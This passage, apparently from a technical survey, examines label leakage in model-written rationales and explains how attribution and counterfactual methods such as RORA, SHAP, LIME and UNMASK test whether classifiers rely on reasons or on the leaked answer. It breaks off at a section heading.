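On both versions of CoS-E, the pipeline scored about 16 points below a model that only answers the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues also measured rationale quality, which they define as the accuracy gained by adding the rationale to the input. Human rationales raised accuracy by 7.8 points on e-SNLI and about 20 on CoS-E. The pipeline's rationales lowered it by 1.6 points on e-SNLI and 12 to 13 on CoS-E. The joint model's rationales lowered it by about half as much, 0.9 points on e-SNLI and about 6 on CoS-E.

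They conclude that a rationale should depend on the predicted label as well as the input. They consider a text annotated for several tasks, such as identifying word senses and what pronouns refer to. A rationale writer given only the text would produce the same rationale for every task. With a single task, the older objection to arguing for a label before choosing one still applies, so the writer may as well learn to predict the label explicitly.

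The quality score doesn't fully support this argument, because it rewards leakage. A joint model's rationale might score higher just because it names the answer more clearly. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that the score also doesn't separate bad rationales from bad predictions. If the joint model picks the wrong label and explains that choice perfectly, the rationale pushes the reader towards the wrong label and gets a negative score.

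The e-SNLI results are weaker evidence of good reasoning. A model given only the human rationale was right 97.7% of the time, compared with 91.0% for one given only the problem. Adding the problem's two sentences to the rationale raised accuracy by only one point. The rationale's advantage is partly legitimate, since annotators were told to make their explanations self-contained, and a good summary can be easier to judge than the original. But much of the advantage probably comes from phrases such as "does not imply", which reveal the label. These phrases may also explain why the pipeline did so well on e-SNLI. The first model wrote rationales without being given a label, yet the second model recovered the correct label from them 89.1% of the time. Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute this to the amount of training data. To imitate human explanations, the first model had to learn when people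 write "does not imply", which is much the same as learning when they choose "neutral".

Whether dependence on the label is harmful depends on the rationale's purpose. A rationale that explains a decision a model has already made has to address that decision, so it may state the label freely. Sun and colleagues likewise hold that leakage doesn't make a rationale less useful to people. Dependence on the label becomes a problem when a second classifier takes the rationale as input. If the model that wrote the rationale was given the correct label, as in the experiment by Dhaini and colleagues, the test score is inflated. If that model had only its own prediction, the score isn't inflated, but the classifier may be copying the prediction and ignoring the argument for it.

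### RORA: scoring a rationale without its leaks

Leakage-adjusted simulatability, which scores leaking and non-leaking rationales separately, breaks down when every rationale leaks, because one group is then empty. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) instead tries to remove the leak from each rationale and measure the information that remains. In the notation above, the target is I(Y; K | X), the value of the reasons to someone who has read the text but not the leaked label. The method has three steps.

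1. Find the leaking words. A small, simple model learns to predict the label from the rationale alone. Jiang and colleagues chose a weak model on purpose, since it can pick up shortcuts such as "cannot" but can't follow an argument. Integrated gradients then score the words, and the method averages each word's score over the whole dataset and marks the words above a threshold.

2. Rewrite them for every label. A T5 model learns to fill in the marked words when it is given a label, the text and the rest of the rationale. For the woman on the stage, it might produce "therefore she cannot be sitting" for contradiction, "therefore she must be sitting" for entailment and "therefore she may be sitting" for neutral. All three versions keep the correct label, contradiction. If a marked word had little to do with the label, the model usually puts the same word back, so marking too many words does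 limited harm.

3. Train an evaluator on all the versions. Relying on "cannot" now gives the right answer in one version and the wrong answer in two, while "standing" and "sitting" are the same in all three. The evaluator Φ minimises

L(Φ) = Σₑ [ Lₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Lₑ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

where Lₑ is the usual cross-entropy loss on the versions rewritten for label e, and w is a multiplier on the evaluator's output. The gradient shows whether that set of versions would favour more confident or less confident outputs. An evaluator that trusted "cannot" would be pulled in opposite directions by different sets, and the penalty, weighted by λ, discourages this.

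A second model, Θ, learns to predict the label from the text alone. The RORA score of a set of rationales is the average, over test items with their original rationales, of

log p_Φ(y | x, r) − log p_Θ(y | x)

Blanking out the leaking words would be simpler, but the blanks can also reveal the label. For example, a blank followed by "ride" where the grammar requires "rides" suggests a missing "does not". Training on both the original and the blanked rationales doesn't solve the problem either, because the evaluator can learn to use the leaked label when it is present and the reasons when it isn't.

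Jiang and colleagues tested the method on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human rationale lists facts, such as that people can ride horses. The empty rationales either state the answer ("The answer is True") or combine the question and its answer into a statement. Four language models that had been told the answers also wrote rationales. The unprotected information gain uses the same kind of evaluator as RORA but omits the three steps.

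| Rationale | Accuracy gain | Unprotected information gain | RORA | Human rating (−1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.138 | 0.121 | 0.115 | – |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.406 | 0.673 | 0.119 | – |
| Question and answer as a statement | 0.376 | 0.505 | 0.043 | – |
| The answer only | 0.406 | 0.673 | 0.038 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.316 | 0.501 | 0.283 | 2.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.311 | 0.412 | 0.253 | 2.32 |
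| Llama 2 7B | 0.121 | 0.155 | 0.100 | 1.16 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 0.071 | 0.102 | 0.061 | 0.39 |

The older measures score the bare answer several times higher than the facts. Its information gain is 0.673, close to the 0.693 that represents the full uncertainty of a coin toss, and adding the facts does not raise it, as the formula for L and K predicts. RORA gives the facts about the same score with and without the answer, and scores both empty rationales near zero. A version with DeBERTa as the evaluator shows the same pattern. On ECQA, though, the question and answer rewritten as a statement still scored 0.325, compared with 1.30 for the human rationales, so RORA does not remove all the effect of leakage there.

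The LLM rows matter more for pipelines like the one in Dhaini and colleagues' experiment. Switching from the unprotected measure to RORA lowers the score of the human-written facts by only 5%, but it lowers the score of GPT-4's rationales by 44% and GPT-3.5's by 39%. These larger drops suggest that LLMs with access to the answer tend to give it away, though they aren't an exact measure of leakage because the stricter training may also weaken the evaluator. GPT-4 still scores well above the human-written facts after the correction, perhaps because its rationales include the steps between those facts.

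RORA's agreement with human ratings is modest. It ranked the four models in the same order as people did, but so did both older measures in the table. For individual rationales, RORA's correlation with the ratings was 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV, an earlier information-based measure.

RORA scores whether a rationale is informative, but Jiang and colleagues note that it doesn't check whether the rationale is true or consistent. They also told their human raters to ignore factual errors, so the ratings can't be used to check this either. The scores also depend on the settings. With a loose threshold or a small λ, leaks get through, and with λ above 100 the evaluator also unlearns the reasons and every score falls towards zero. Because step 1 gives each word a single score for the whole dataset, it would probably miss the sentence order that gave away the answers in ECQA. In the "cannot"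 example, the leak is also part of stating the reason, so no edit can cleanly separate the two.

A bigger limitation for judging a pipeline is that RORA trains its own evaluator. A high score means that a model could learn something from the reasons, but the pipeline's classifier may still have learned only the leaks. A direct test would be to give the finished classifier a rewritten rationale from step 2, such as "She is standing, therefore she must be sitting", and see whether it switches to entailment. Dhaini and colleagues report neither such a test nor the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the explanation.

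More recent work has used simpler checks. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how much the opening part of one model's reasoning helps another model, and discards any measurement where that part already reveals the answer. Fixed patterns detect the answer in mathematics problems, most often by finding the box that marks a final result, and an LLM looks for it in multiple-choice questions. These checks work for answers stated outright, but would miss a word like "cannot" that only hints at the label. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, an LLM judge rates misinformation rationales on criteria from an earlier paper. One criterion is whether a rationale adds knowledge beyond the claim, which a restated verdict does not. But another is how far the rationale agrees with the correct label, and merely restating the correct verdict should get a perfect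 score on that.

### TAPE: passing on the answer by design

Some systems deliberately pass the LLM's answer to the classifier. *Harnessing Explanations* (He, Bresson and colleagues, 2023) describes TAPE, which sorts research papers into subject areas using their text and citations. GPT-3.5 reads a paper's title and abstract, ranks the most likely categories, and explains its choices. TAPE trains one DeBERTa model on the title and abstract and another on the explanation alone to produce two sets of features, and converts the ranked list into a third. Three graph neural networks, each using one set, combine a paper's features with those of the papers it cites or that cite it, then predict its subject area. TAPE averages their predictions.

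The explanation names the answer. In the paper's main example, GPT-3.5 writes that the topic "is related to computer vision (cs.CV)", using the exact code of the category. Unlike the explainers in Dhaini and colleagues' experiment, though, GPT-3.5 never sees the correct label, so it passes on its own guess. (He and colleagues use "label leakage" for a different problem, that GPT-3.5 may have read the test papers during its training. To rule this out, they tested TAPE on papers from 2023, where it scored 84.2% and GPT-3.5 alone scored 73.6%.)

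On ogbn-arxiv, a set of 169,343 computer science papers, GPT-3.5's first guess was right 73.5% of the time. A DeBERTa model that read the titles and abstracts scored 73.6%, and one that read only GPT-3.5's explanations scored 74.3%, less than a point above GPT-3.5's own answer. An ablation supports this. The table gives the accuracy of three types of graph network when each uses a single source, and when TAPE combines all three.

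| Graph network | Title and abstract | Explanation | Ranked list only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 75.0% | 74.6% | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| SAGE | 74.2% | 75.4% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| RevGAT | 75.0% | 75.3% | 75.2% | 77.5% |

A list of categories without reasons scores almost as well as the explanation. But scores for each source alone don't show how much the explanation adds to the combined system, because sources with similar accuracy can correct each other's mistakes.

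DeBERTa doesn't always just copy the LLM's answer. When Llama 2 replaced GPT-3.5 on a set of medical papers about diabetes, Llama 2's answers were right only 39.6% of the time, but the DeBERTa model in that comparison scored 91.2%. DeBERTa's scores change with the choice of LLM, so its input presumably included Llama 2's explanations. For these papers, the LLM was prompted to quote from the text, and DeBERTa may have relied on those quotations when the answers were poor.

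He and colleagues also offer a theorem on when explanations help. Let Z be the smaller model's representation of the text, Z_L the LLM's representation, and E the explanation. They assume that E captures almost everything in Z_L, leaving an uncertainty of ε, and that Z_L would reduce the uncertainty about the label y by some larger amount ε′. Then

H(y | Z, E) ≤ H(y | Z, Z_L) + H(Z_L | E) = H(y | Z) − ε′ + ε < H(y | Z)

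so the explanation makes the label easier to predict. This is conditional information again, and it makes no distinction between reasons and answers. An explanation that contained nothing except GPT-3.5's guess would also lower the uncertainty, provided that the guess is sometimes right where the smaller model is unsure.

This is a good defence of the design for a system whose only aim is accuracy. GPT-3.5's prediction is available for every new paper, so using it isn't cheating, and it draws on knowledge that DeBERTa lacks. Removing the category names from the explanations, as RORA would, might throw away the most useful part. The price was also modest, at about $128 for all 169,343 papers.

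The defence doesn't extend to claims about why the system was right. In a case study, a graph network that used the text of one diabetes paper chose "experimentally induced diabetes", while one that used GPT-3.5's explanation chose the correct label, type 2. He and colleagues credit GPT-3.5's reasoning and its knowledge that two mouse strains mentioned in the paper are common models of type 2 diabetes. But the explanation also names type 2 diabetes, so a classifier could have taken the label from it without any information about the mice.

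## What SHAP and LIME show about a classifier that reads rationales

Developers usually use SHAP or LIME to check whether a classifier like TAPE's relied on the reasons in an explanation or copied the answer. A high score for the rationale's words is some evidence that the classifier uses them, but it doesn't establish that the prediction would change without the rationale, or that the rationale reflects the text.

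### How SHAP scores a word

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, takes its formula from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are tokens and the winnings are the prediction. Let v(S) be the classifier's output when it receives only the tokens in the set S and the rest are masked. With n tokens in the whole set N, the score of token i is

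φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The last bracket is the change in the output when token i is added to the tokens in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the tokens in S come before i. The score is therefore the average change in the output from adding i, taken over all orderings of the tokens.

A text's SHAP scores add up to the difference between the classifier's output for the full input and its output for a fully masked one. Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values combine this property with two others. The first is that a missing token scores zero, and the second is that a token's score can't fall if the model changes so that the token contributes at least as much to every combination of other tokens.

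An exact calculation for 60 tokens would need more than a billion billion masked inputs, so SHAP estimates the scores. One method draws a random order of the tokens, masks token i and everything after it, runs the classifier, then restores token i and runs it again. The difference between the two outputs is one sample of φᵢ. Another method, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear model to the classifier's outputs on many random masks. With ten tokens, a mask that keeps one or nine of them gets 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. For text, developers often use the partition explainer, which masks groups of neighbouring tokens and then splits the groups.

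### How LIME fits a local model

LIME comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It explains one prediction in four steps:

1. Make many copies of the text x, each with a random selection of words deleted.
2. Run the classifier f on each copy z.
3. Give each copy the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance from the original text and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
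4. Choose at most K words and fit a linear model g to the outputs by minimising Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))².

The linear model has one weight per chosen word, and these weights are the explanation. They describe the classifier's behavior only on texts similar to the one being explained. Because the copies are random, a second run can give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty.

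### The case for using them

SHAP and LIME both query the classifier, so they can expose a pattern that nobody thought to look for. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. A SHAP or LIME plot for SHIELD could expose reliance on "non-hateful" in the same way.

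Asking an LLM which words mattered seems to work much less well than SHAP. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied a BERT-type classifier that judges whether medical studies are methodologically rigorous. GPT-4o could mask tokens and see the classifier's outputs before scoring every token. To test the scores, they masked the top-ranked tokens step by step and averaged the change in the classifier's probability. The average was 0.222 for SHAP and 0.225 for integrated gradients, the method used in TARGE, but at most 0.029 for GPT-4o. SHAP's partition explainer needed 86 masked versions of a 512-token text, while GPT-4o tried several hundred.

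Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, found something similar with encoders that rate teachers' feedback in classroom transcripts. They used SHAP to score whole sentences. Deleting the ten highest-scoring sentences typically changed the encoders' ratings more than deleting ten chosen by an LLM. The test favours SHAP somewhat, since SHAP computes its scores from the encoder's own responses to missing sentences, but an explanation of a classifier ought to depend on those responses.

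More than one explanation can pass such a test. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, SHAP and integrated gradients did equally well, yet their token scores correlated at only 0.367.

A highlighted word also doesn't explain how the classifier used it. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) shows an example in which a BERT classifier found no abnormality in a medical note and LIME ranked "no" as the top word. The classifier may have used "no" as part of a phrase like "no fracture", or it may have just counted how often "no" appeared. *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) describes a BERT system that passes LIME and SHAP highlights to a small LLM, which writes a justification for the label. The paper calls the highlights and the justification "diagnostic aids rather than a causal account".

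### Credit is not dependence

A post and its rationale often contain the same evidence, and Shapley values can mislead when they do. Treat the whole text T as one part of the input and the whole rationale R as the other, and suppose a fused classifier gives these probabilities of "hateful":

| Input | Probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Text only | 0.90 |
| Rationale only | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.95 |

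There are two possible orders. If R arrives first, it raises the probability by 0.40, and if it arrives second, by 0.05. Its Shapley value is the average:

φ_R = ½ · [ (0.90 − 0.50) + (0.95 − 0.90) ] = 0.225

T gets the same score, and the two scores add up to 0.45, the full rise in probability from 0.50 to 0.95. A developer could truthfully report that the rationale received half of the credit. Yet deleting the rationale would lower the probability by only 0.05 and would not change any label.

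Both numbers are correct. They differ because the Shapley value includes the case in which the classifier has no text to read, which never occurs in a fused system, while the deletion test covers only the case in which the text is present. Deleting the text instead would also cause a drop of just 0.05, so this classifier can work from either input and hasn't bypassed the rationale in favour of the text.

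LIME's scores in this example depend on its distance weights. If all four inputs have equal weight, each part scores 0.225, as with SHAP. If the full input has a weight of 1, each single part 0.5 and the empty input 0.1, each part scores 0.12. As the weight of the empty input shrinks to zero, the score approaches 0.05, the effect of deleting one part from the full input. Two developers who apply LIME to the same prediction with different weights could therefore get scores for the rationale that differ by a factor of four.

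*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) shows that a feature can have a positive Shapley value even when it adds nothing to the prediction once the other features are known. In its example, X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and only X₃ directly influences the outcome. X₁ is useless for prediction once X₃ is known, but it still receives 0.33 of the 3 units of credit because it helps in the orders where it comes first. The paper proposes replacing a feature's average contribution across orders with its minimum, which would give the rationale 0.05 in the table above. The method's guarantee requires that if a feature is useless alongside some set of features, it stays useless when more are added. A classifier's output for a single text need not meet this condition.

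A rationale that affects the prediction can also have a Shapley value of zero, because positive and negative contributions can cancel (*Null importance*, 2026). Suppose the probability is 0.50 with neither the text nor the rationale, 0.90 with the text alone, 0.70 with the rationale alone and 0.70 with both. The rationale raises the probability by 0.20 when it is added before the text and lowers it by 0.20 when it is added after. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, which is zero, but deleting it would raise the probability from 0.70 to 0.90.

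Scoring individual tokens makes the comparison harder still, because the credit for a long rationale is spread over many words. Adding up the token scores for each source helps, but the total generally differs from the score the rationale would get as a single unit. The partition explainer avoids this discrepancy if its first split falls between the post and the rationale.

### Which arrow the plot explains

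A fused classifier computes f(x, r(x)), where x is the post and r(x) is the LLM's rationale for it. SHAP normally masks words in both texts without regenerating the rationale. Masking a word in the rationale therefore tests that word's effect on the label, but masking a word in the post tests only its direct effect, not its effect through the rationale.

Take the post "Everyone from that town is vermin. Keep them out." and suppose the classifier gives "hateful" a probability of 0.95. Masking "vermin" in the post might lower this to 0.93, since the rationale still mentions vermin. If the LLM writes a new rationale for the masked post, it may mention only the call for exclusion, and the probability might drop to 0.70. The word's total effect is then 0.25, of which 0.23 passes through the rationale:

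f(x, r(x)) − f(x′, r(x′)) = [ f(x, r(x)) − f(x′, r(x)) ] + [ f(x′, r(x)) − f(x′, r(x′)) ]

where x′ is the masked post. An ordinary SHAP plot would make "vermin" in the post look unimportant, even though it led to most of the evidence. In a rationale-only design, SHAP can't score the post's words at all unless the LLM runs again for every masked version.

### The food-hazard plot

*LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning* (Balek, Sýkora and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that turns texts into a table of named features instead of written rationales. GPT-4o proposes the features from a task description and 40 sample rows, and the smaller GPT-4o mini fills in their values for each text. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, then predicts the label. Like the classifier in a rationale-only design, the forest receives only the LLM's output,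 though it isn't an encoder.

One task was to sort 6,644 food incident reports by hazard type. The forest reached 93% accuracy, compared with 91% for a classifier that used weighted word counts. In Balek and colleagues' SHAP plot for biological hazards, the most important feature was "hazard_type_biological", which they note is the LLM's own prediction of the target label. Mentions of Salmonella and of contamination as the reason for the recall also ranked highly.

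The plot shows that the forest relies heavily on an answer the LLM has already given, which a developer who looked only at the accuracy would have missed. But SHAP only explains how the forest uses its features, so the plot can't show why GPT-4o mini chose "biological", which is the decision that most needs explaining. That choice may have been based on a mention of Salmonella in the report, the type of product, or a well-known recall in the model's training data.

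The plot also can't show how much the forest depends on that feature. A report that mentions Salmonella is almost certainly about a biological hazard, so the other features may carry much the same information, as T and R do in the example above. Balek and colleagues don't report the accuracy without "hazard_type". They also don't edit the reports and regenerate the features, although generating them for the whole dataset cost only $1.42.

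Asking people to rate the features' relevance wouldn't have exposed the problem, because a feature that restates the label is highly relevant. Balek and colleagues had 41 people rate the relevance of the generated features across five datasets, and only 4 of 100 features came out as clearly irrelevant.

An inaccurate classifier can also produce a sensible plot. On sentences from a white supremacist forum, the top feature for hate speech was the presence of racial slurs, but the forest's accuracy was 65%. Always answering "no hate speech" would have scored 87%. The forest did, however, find 54% of the hateful sentences, compared with 14% for the word-count classifier.

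### What takes the place of a missing word

Computing v(S) requires running the classifier without some of its input, but BERT can't take input with gaps, so something has to replace the missing words, such as a mask token, padding or words from another text. This choice of baseline changes the scores.

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) examines a BERT sentiment classifier that labels "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. To score "plot", SHAP compares inputs that contain it with inputs that contain a substitute. In one comparison, where "brief" also replaced "confusing", the classifier gave "plot is fun but brief" a 3% probability of being negative and "practice is fun but brief" 51%. Because "practice" happened to push the prediction further towards negative than "plot" did, "plot" looked like evidence for a positive review. SHAP misranked "plot" and "but" in many runs,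 both with random substitutes and with substitutes a language model chose to fit the context.

Lu's remedy is to give less weight to a substitute that itself points to a label. On BERT, this improved the results of three deletion-style tests across five datasets. However, the algorithm as written multiplies the classifier's output by the weight instead of taking a weighted average, so the scores no longer add up to the prediction and are useful only as a ranking. Lu's "faithful" ranking for the example also comes from deletion-style tests, which need their own baseline.

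A classifier can favour one label even when its input contains no words. Zhou and colleagues used a sequence of padding tokens as the starting point for integrated gradients, and their classifier gave it an 11.7% probability of describing a rigorous study, although 41.5% of the sampled studies were rigorous. This low starting probability may have inflated the scores of words that indicate rigour.

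For a classifier that reads rationales, the choice of baseline can determine whether bypass shows up. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the Shapley value. The interventional version replaces missing features without regard to the rest of the input, and the conditional version replaces them with values that are likely given the rest. The paper notes that the two agree only when the features are independent, which a post and its rationale clearly are not.

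Imagine a classifier that ignores the rationale completely. It gives "hateful" a probability of 0.95 for hateful posts and 0.05 for the others, which are equally common. Under the conditional version, seeing only a rationale for hatefulness implies that the missing post is hateful, so the expected output is 0.95. The rationale's score is then

φ_R = ½ · [ (0.95 − 0.50) + (0.95 − 0.95) ] = 0.225

Conditional SHAP gives the rationale half of the credit even though the classifier never uses it. The interventional version pairs the rationale with random posts, which leaves the expected output at 0.50 and gives the rationale a score of zero. This makes it the better choice for detecting bypass. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional expectations but suggest assuming that features are independent to simplify the calculation, so a paper that reports "SHAP values" should specify the version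 used.

The interventional version has its own weakness because it runs the classifier on inputs unlike any it was trained on. For example, it can pair a hateful post with a rationale for a harmless one, or remove the rationale when every training post had one. A drop in probability may then be partly due to the unfamiliar input.

Deleting single words causes a similar problem. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note that LIME can reduce "The movie was bad" to "movie bad", and that a classifier's outputs on such fragments are unreliable. Their method keeps the selected words and has an LLM fill the gaps with fluent text. It aims for half of the copies to keep the original label and half to change it. On HateXplain, its scores ranked human-highlighted words better than LIME's did, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.627 against 0.336. A random ranking would score 0.5, so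 LIME's result suggests a problem with the set-up. More importantly, agreement with human highlights measures plausibility, and Mihaila and colleagues report no deletion test to support their claim that faithfulness improved. The LLM's own associations with hateful text also influence the copies that are supposed to change the label.

### UNMASK: removing a pattern instead of scoring words

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) starts with a suspected pattern and tests whether a trained classifier relies on it. An LLM reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as short code that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps a pattern only if statistical tests link it to a particular label and a second sample confirms the link. These first steps provide evidence only about the data, not about the classifier.

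The next steps concern the classifier. UNMASK first checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the correct label is different. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another LLM checks the meaning. With x as the original, x′ as the rewritten text and y as the associated label, the effect is

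Δp = p(y | x′) − p(y | x)

If the average is clearly negative, the classifier was relying on the pattern or on something else that the rewriting removed. The table shows five of the ten patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava tested on MNLI, a large entailment dataset. The odds ratio is the factor by which a pattern multiplies the odds of its label in the data. The probability changes appear to be for BERT.

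| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change in probability (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT only |
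| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

In all, UNMASK confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The two encoders had therefore learned different shortcuts from the same data, which no analysis of the data alone could have revealed. Ravuru and Srivastava present the last row as evidence that a classifier needn't exploit a strong correlation. But the average change of 7.4 points is close to that for ordinary negation, and the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to reach significance.

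The sentiment results show how UNMASK differs from SHAP. On two film-review datasets, words such as "excellent" and "awful" were strongly associated with the labels, but removing them changed the average probability by less than one point, and UNMASK confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. SHAP would presumably still give "excellent" a high score. The two results are compatible because the classifier needs some praise but not that particular word, and UNMASK's rewriting, which keeps the meaning, can replace "excellent" with other praise.

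The same distinction matters for label leakage. In the explanation about the woman on the stage, SHAP might highlight both "standing" and "cannot". A rewrite such as "She is standing, and nobody stands and sits at once" removes "cannot" and keeps the reason. If the probability of contradiction then falls sharply, the classifier was relying on "cannot". Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test rationales, but their method should be easy to apply to them.

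UNMASK's main weakness is how it rewrites examples. In a manual check of 100 rewritten examples, 94 kept the correct label, but UNMASK often removes several patterns at once, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat Δp as an upper limit on the effect of any one of them. On a dataset of toxic comments, removing insults such as "idiot" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by about 67 points. But a comment may no longer be toxic without its insult, in which case the probability should fall. The patterns must also be simple enough to express in code, which rules out testing for a subtly slanted argument.

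### Testing a finished pipeline

A developer with a trained fused classifier can combine these methods in four steps, from the cheapest to the most expensive.

1. **Group the attribution by source.** Treat the post and the rationale as two units and run the classifier with both, with each alone and with neither. This takes four runs per text and gives exact Shapley values for the chosen baseline, with no sampling. The four probabilities belong in the report alongside the scores, since they show whether the two sources are redundant. Trying several neutral fillers for the missing part shows how much the baseline matters. Word-level SHAP or LIME is still worth running to look for odd words.

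2. **Delete the rationale.** Record the average change in probability across the test set and the number of labels that flip, then do the same for the post. If only the post's deletion matters, bypass is likely. If neither deletion matters much, the sources are probably redundant, and deletion can't show which one the classifier would follow if they disagreed.

3. **Swap the rationale.** Run the counterfactual test with a rationale that supports another label. In the redundancy example, the probability of "hateful" might stay at 0.90 or drop to 0.20, and nothing in the four original probabilities says which. A second swap tests for leakage by inserting a rationale from an unrelated post with the same label. If a hateful post about a town keeps its label with equal confidence when its rationale describes an insult to a religion, the classifier may be reading only the verdict. It may also be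 relying on the post, so this swap is informative only if the first one changed the prediction. Rewriting the rationale to remove words like "hateful" or "cannot", as UNMASK would, tests the leak more directly.

4. **Change the post and run the LLM again.** Replace "vermin" with "friendly" and "Keep them out" with "Let them in", and generate a new rationale. Then compare the original prediction with the predictions for the edited post with its old rationale and with its new one. If the new rationale still complains of dehumanising language, the LLM isn't describing the post, however closely the classifier follows it. The developer should also make an edit that shouldn't matter, such as changing "town" to "village", and run the LLM several times on the unedited post. Otherwise, ordinary variation in the LLM's wording could look like a response to the evidence.

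## Rationales used only as training targets

In the training-target design, as in ARG-D and FactGuard-D, the finished classifier receives no rationale as input. A developer therefore has none to delete or swap, and label leakage from rationales can't inflate the test score. The question is whether training on rationales makes the network rely on the reasons they give.

### Students that write a label and a rationale

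A text-generating model can learn to write both. For *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), Hsieh and colleagues trained small models on two tasks at once, writing the label of a text and writing an LLM's rationale for it. The loss is a weighted sum,

L = L_label + λ · L_rationale

where each part is the cross-entropy over the words of that output, and λ sets the weight of the rationale. In a fused classifier, the rationale's weight almost stops changing once the text alone fits the labels. Here L_rationale still produces error at that point, so it keeps adjusting the parameters that the two tasks share. But neither part of the loss penalises a model that picks the label in one way and composes the rationale in another.

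Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *HARE*, trained students from the T5 and GPT-2 families to detect hate speech by writing the label first and GPT-3.5's rationale second. For a post x, label y and rationale r, the loss on the combined output splits in two:

−log p(y, r | x) = −log p(y | x) − log p(r | x, y)

The student predicts the label from the post alone, before it writes a rationale, and could stop there. The second term trains it to justify the label it has just written. A developer could test how readily it does this by starting its output with the wrong label. If the student then writes an equally fluent rationale for that label, its fluent rationale for the right one is poor evidence of how it decided.

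The rationales improved accuracy. On SBIC, a set of social media posts, a large Flan-T5 student scored 81.7% when trained on labels alone, 83.5% with short human notes on the targeted group and the implied meaning, and 85.2% with GPT-3.5's rationales. On HateXplain, without further training, the label-only student scored 64.4% and the one trained on GPT-3.5's rationales scored 70.7%. The student also outperformed GPT-3.5, which scored 80.1% on SBIC, and 73.5% when it had to reason before answering. One reason may be that Yang and colleagues discarded a rationale if GPT-3.5's verdict was wrong, and trained the student on the label alone for that post.

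They also had GPT-4 grade the students' explanations of 50 hateful posts that every student had labelled correctly. The students trained on GPT-3.5's rationales got higher grades, but these grades only measure how plausible the explanations are.

### Teaching an encoder which words matter

An encoder can't write sentences, so its target has to be a set of words in the text. One method adds a second output layer that gives each token i a probability qᵢ of belonging to the rationale. With rᵢ = 1 for the rationale's tokens and 0 for the others, the extra loss over n tokens is

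L_mark = −(1/n) Σᵢ ( rᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − rᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ) )

For the post about the town, training would raise q for "vermin" and lower it for "Everyone". A different layer computes the label from the CLS vector, so a classifier could mark "vermin" correctly and still base the label on "town".

The other method trains the classifier's own attributions. During training, it scores the words by attention or gradients and penalises differences between those scores and the rationale. Researchers have mostly tested this with words that humans highlighted. Words extracted by an LLM, like SHIELD's lists, could replace them, but the classifier could evade the loss in the same ways.

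In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained only one of BERT's 144 attention heads, which are parallel sets of attention weights. On HateXplain, the head's agreement with human highlights reached an F1 score of 0.539, compared with 0.130 for ordinary BERT attention. A highlight counts as correct if it overlaps the human one by more than half. Comprehensiveness was slightly worse (0.417 against 0.447) and sufficiency was better (−0.013 against 0.057), so of these two measures only sufficiency supports the claim that the explanations are "more faithful" than BERT's. The comparison is rough because the figures for ordinary BERT come from Mathew and colleagues' earlier experiments.

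The gap was much wider on a Portuguese dataset. Deleting the words the trained head highlighted lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.454. In an ordinary classifier built on the same encoder, confidence fell by 0.909 after deleting the words LIME highlighted and by 0.846 after deleting SHAP's, although both sets matched the human highlights less well than the trained head's did.

In one harmless post that used a reclaimed slur, the head put 99% of its attention on the slur, and the classifier correctly labelled the post inoffensive. Eilertsen and colleagues see this as a sign that the model considers identity terms in context. But a moderator who saw the slur highlighted would expect the opposite label. The head may have learned to find the kind of word that annotators highlight, whether or not it decides the label. The extra loss applied only to hateful and offensive posts, so the head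 had no training target for what to highlight in harmless ones.

### Whether the classifier uses the highlighted words

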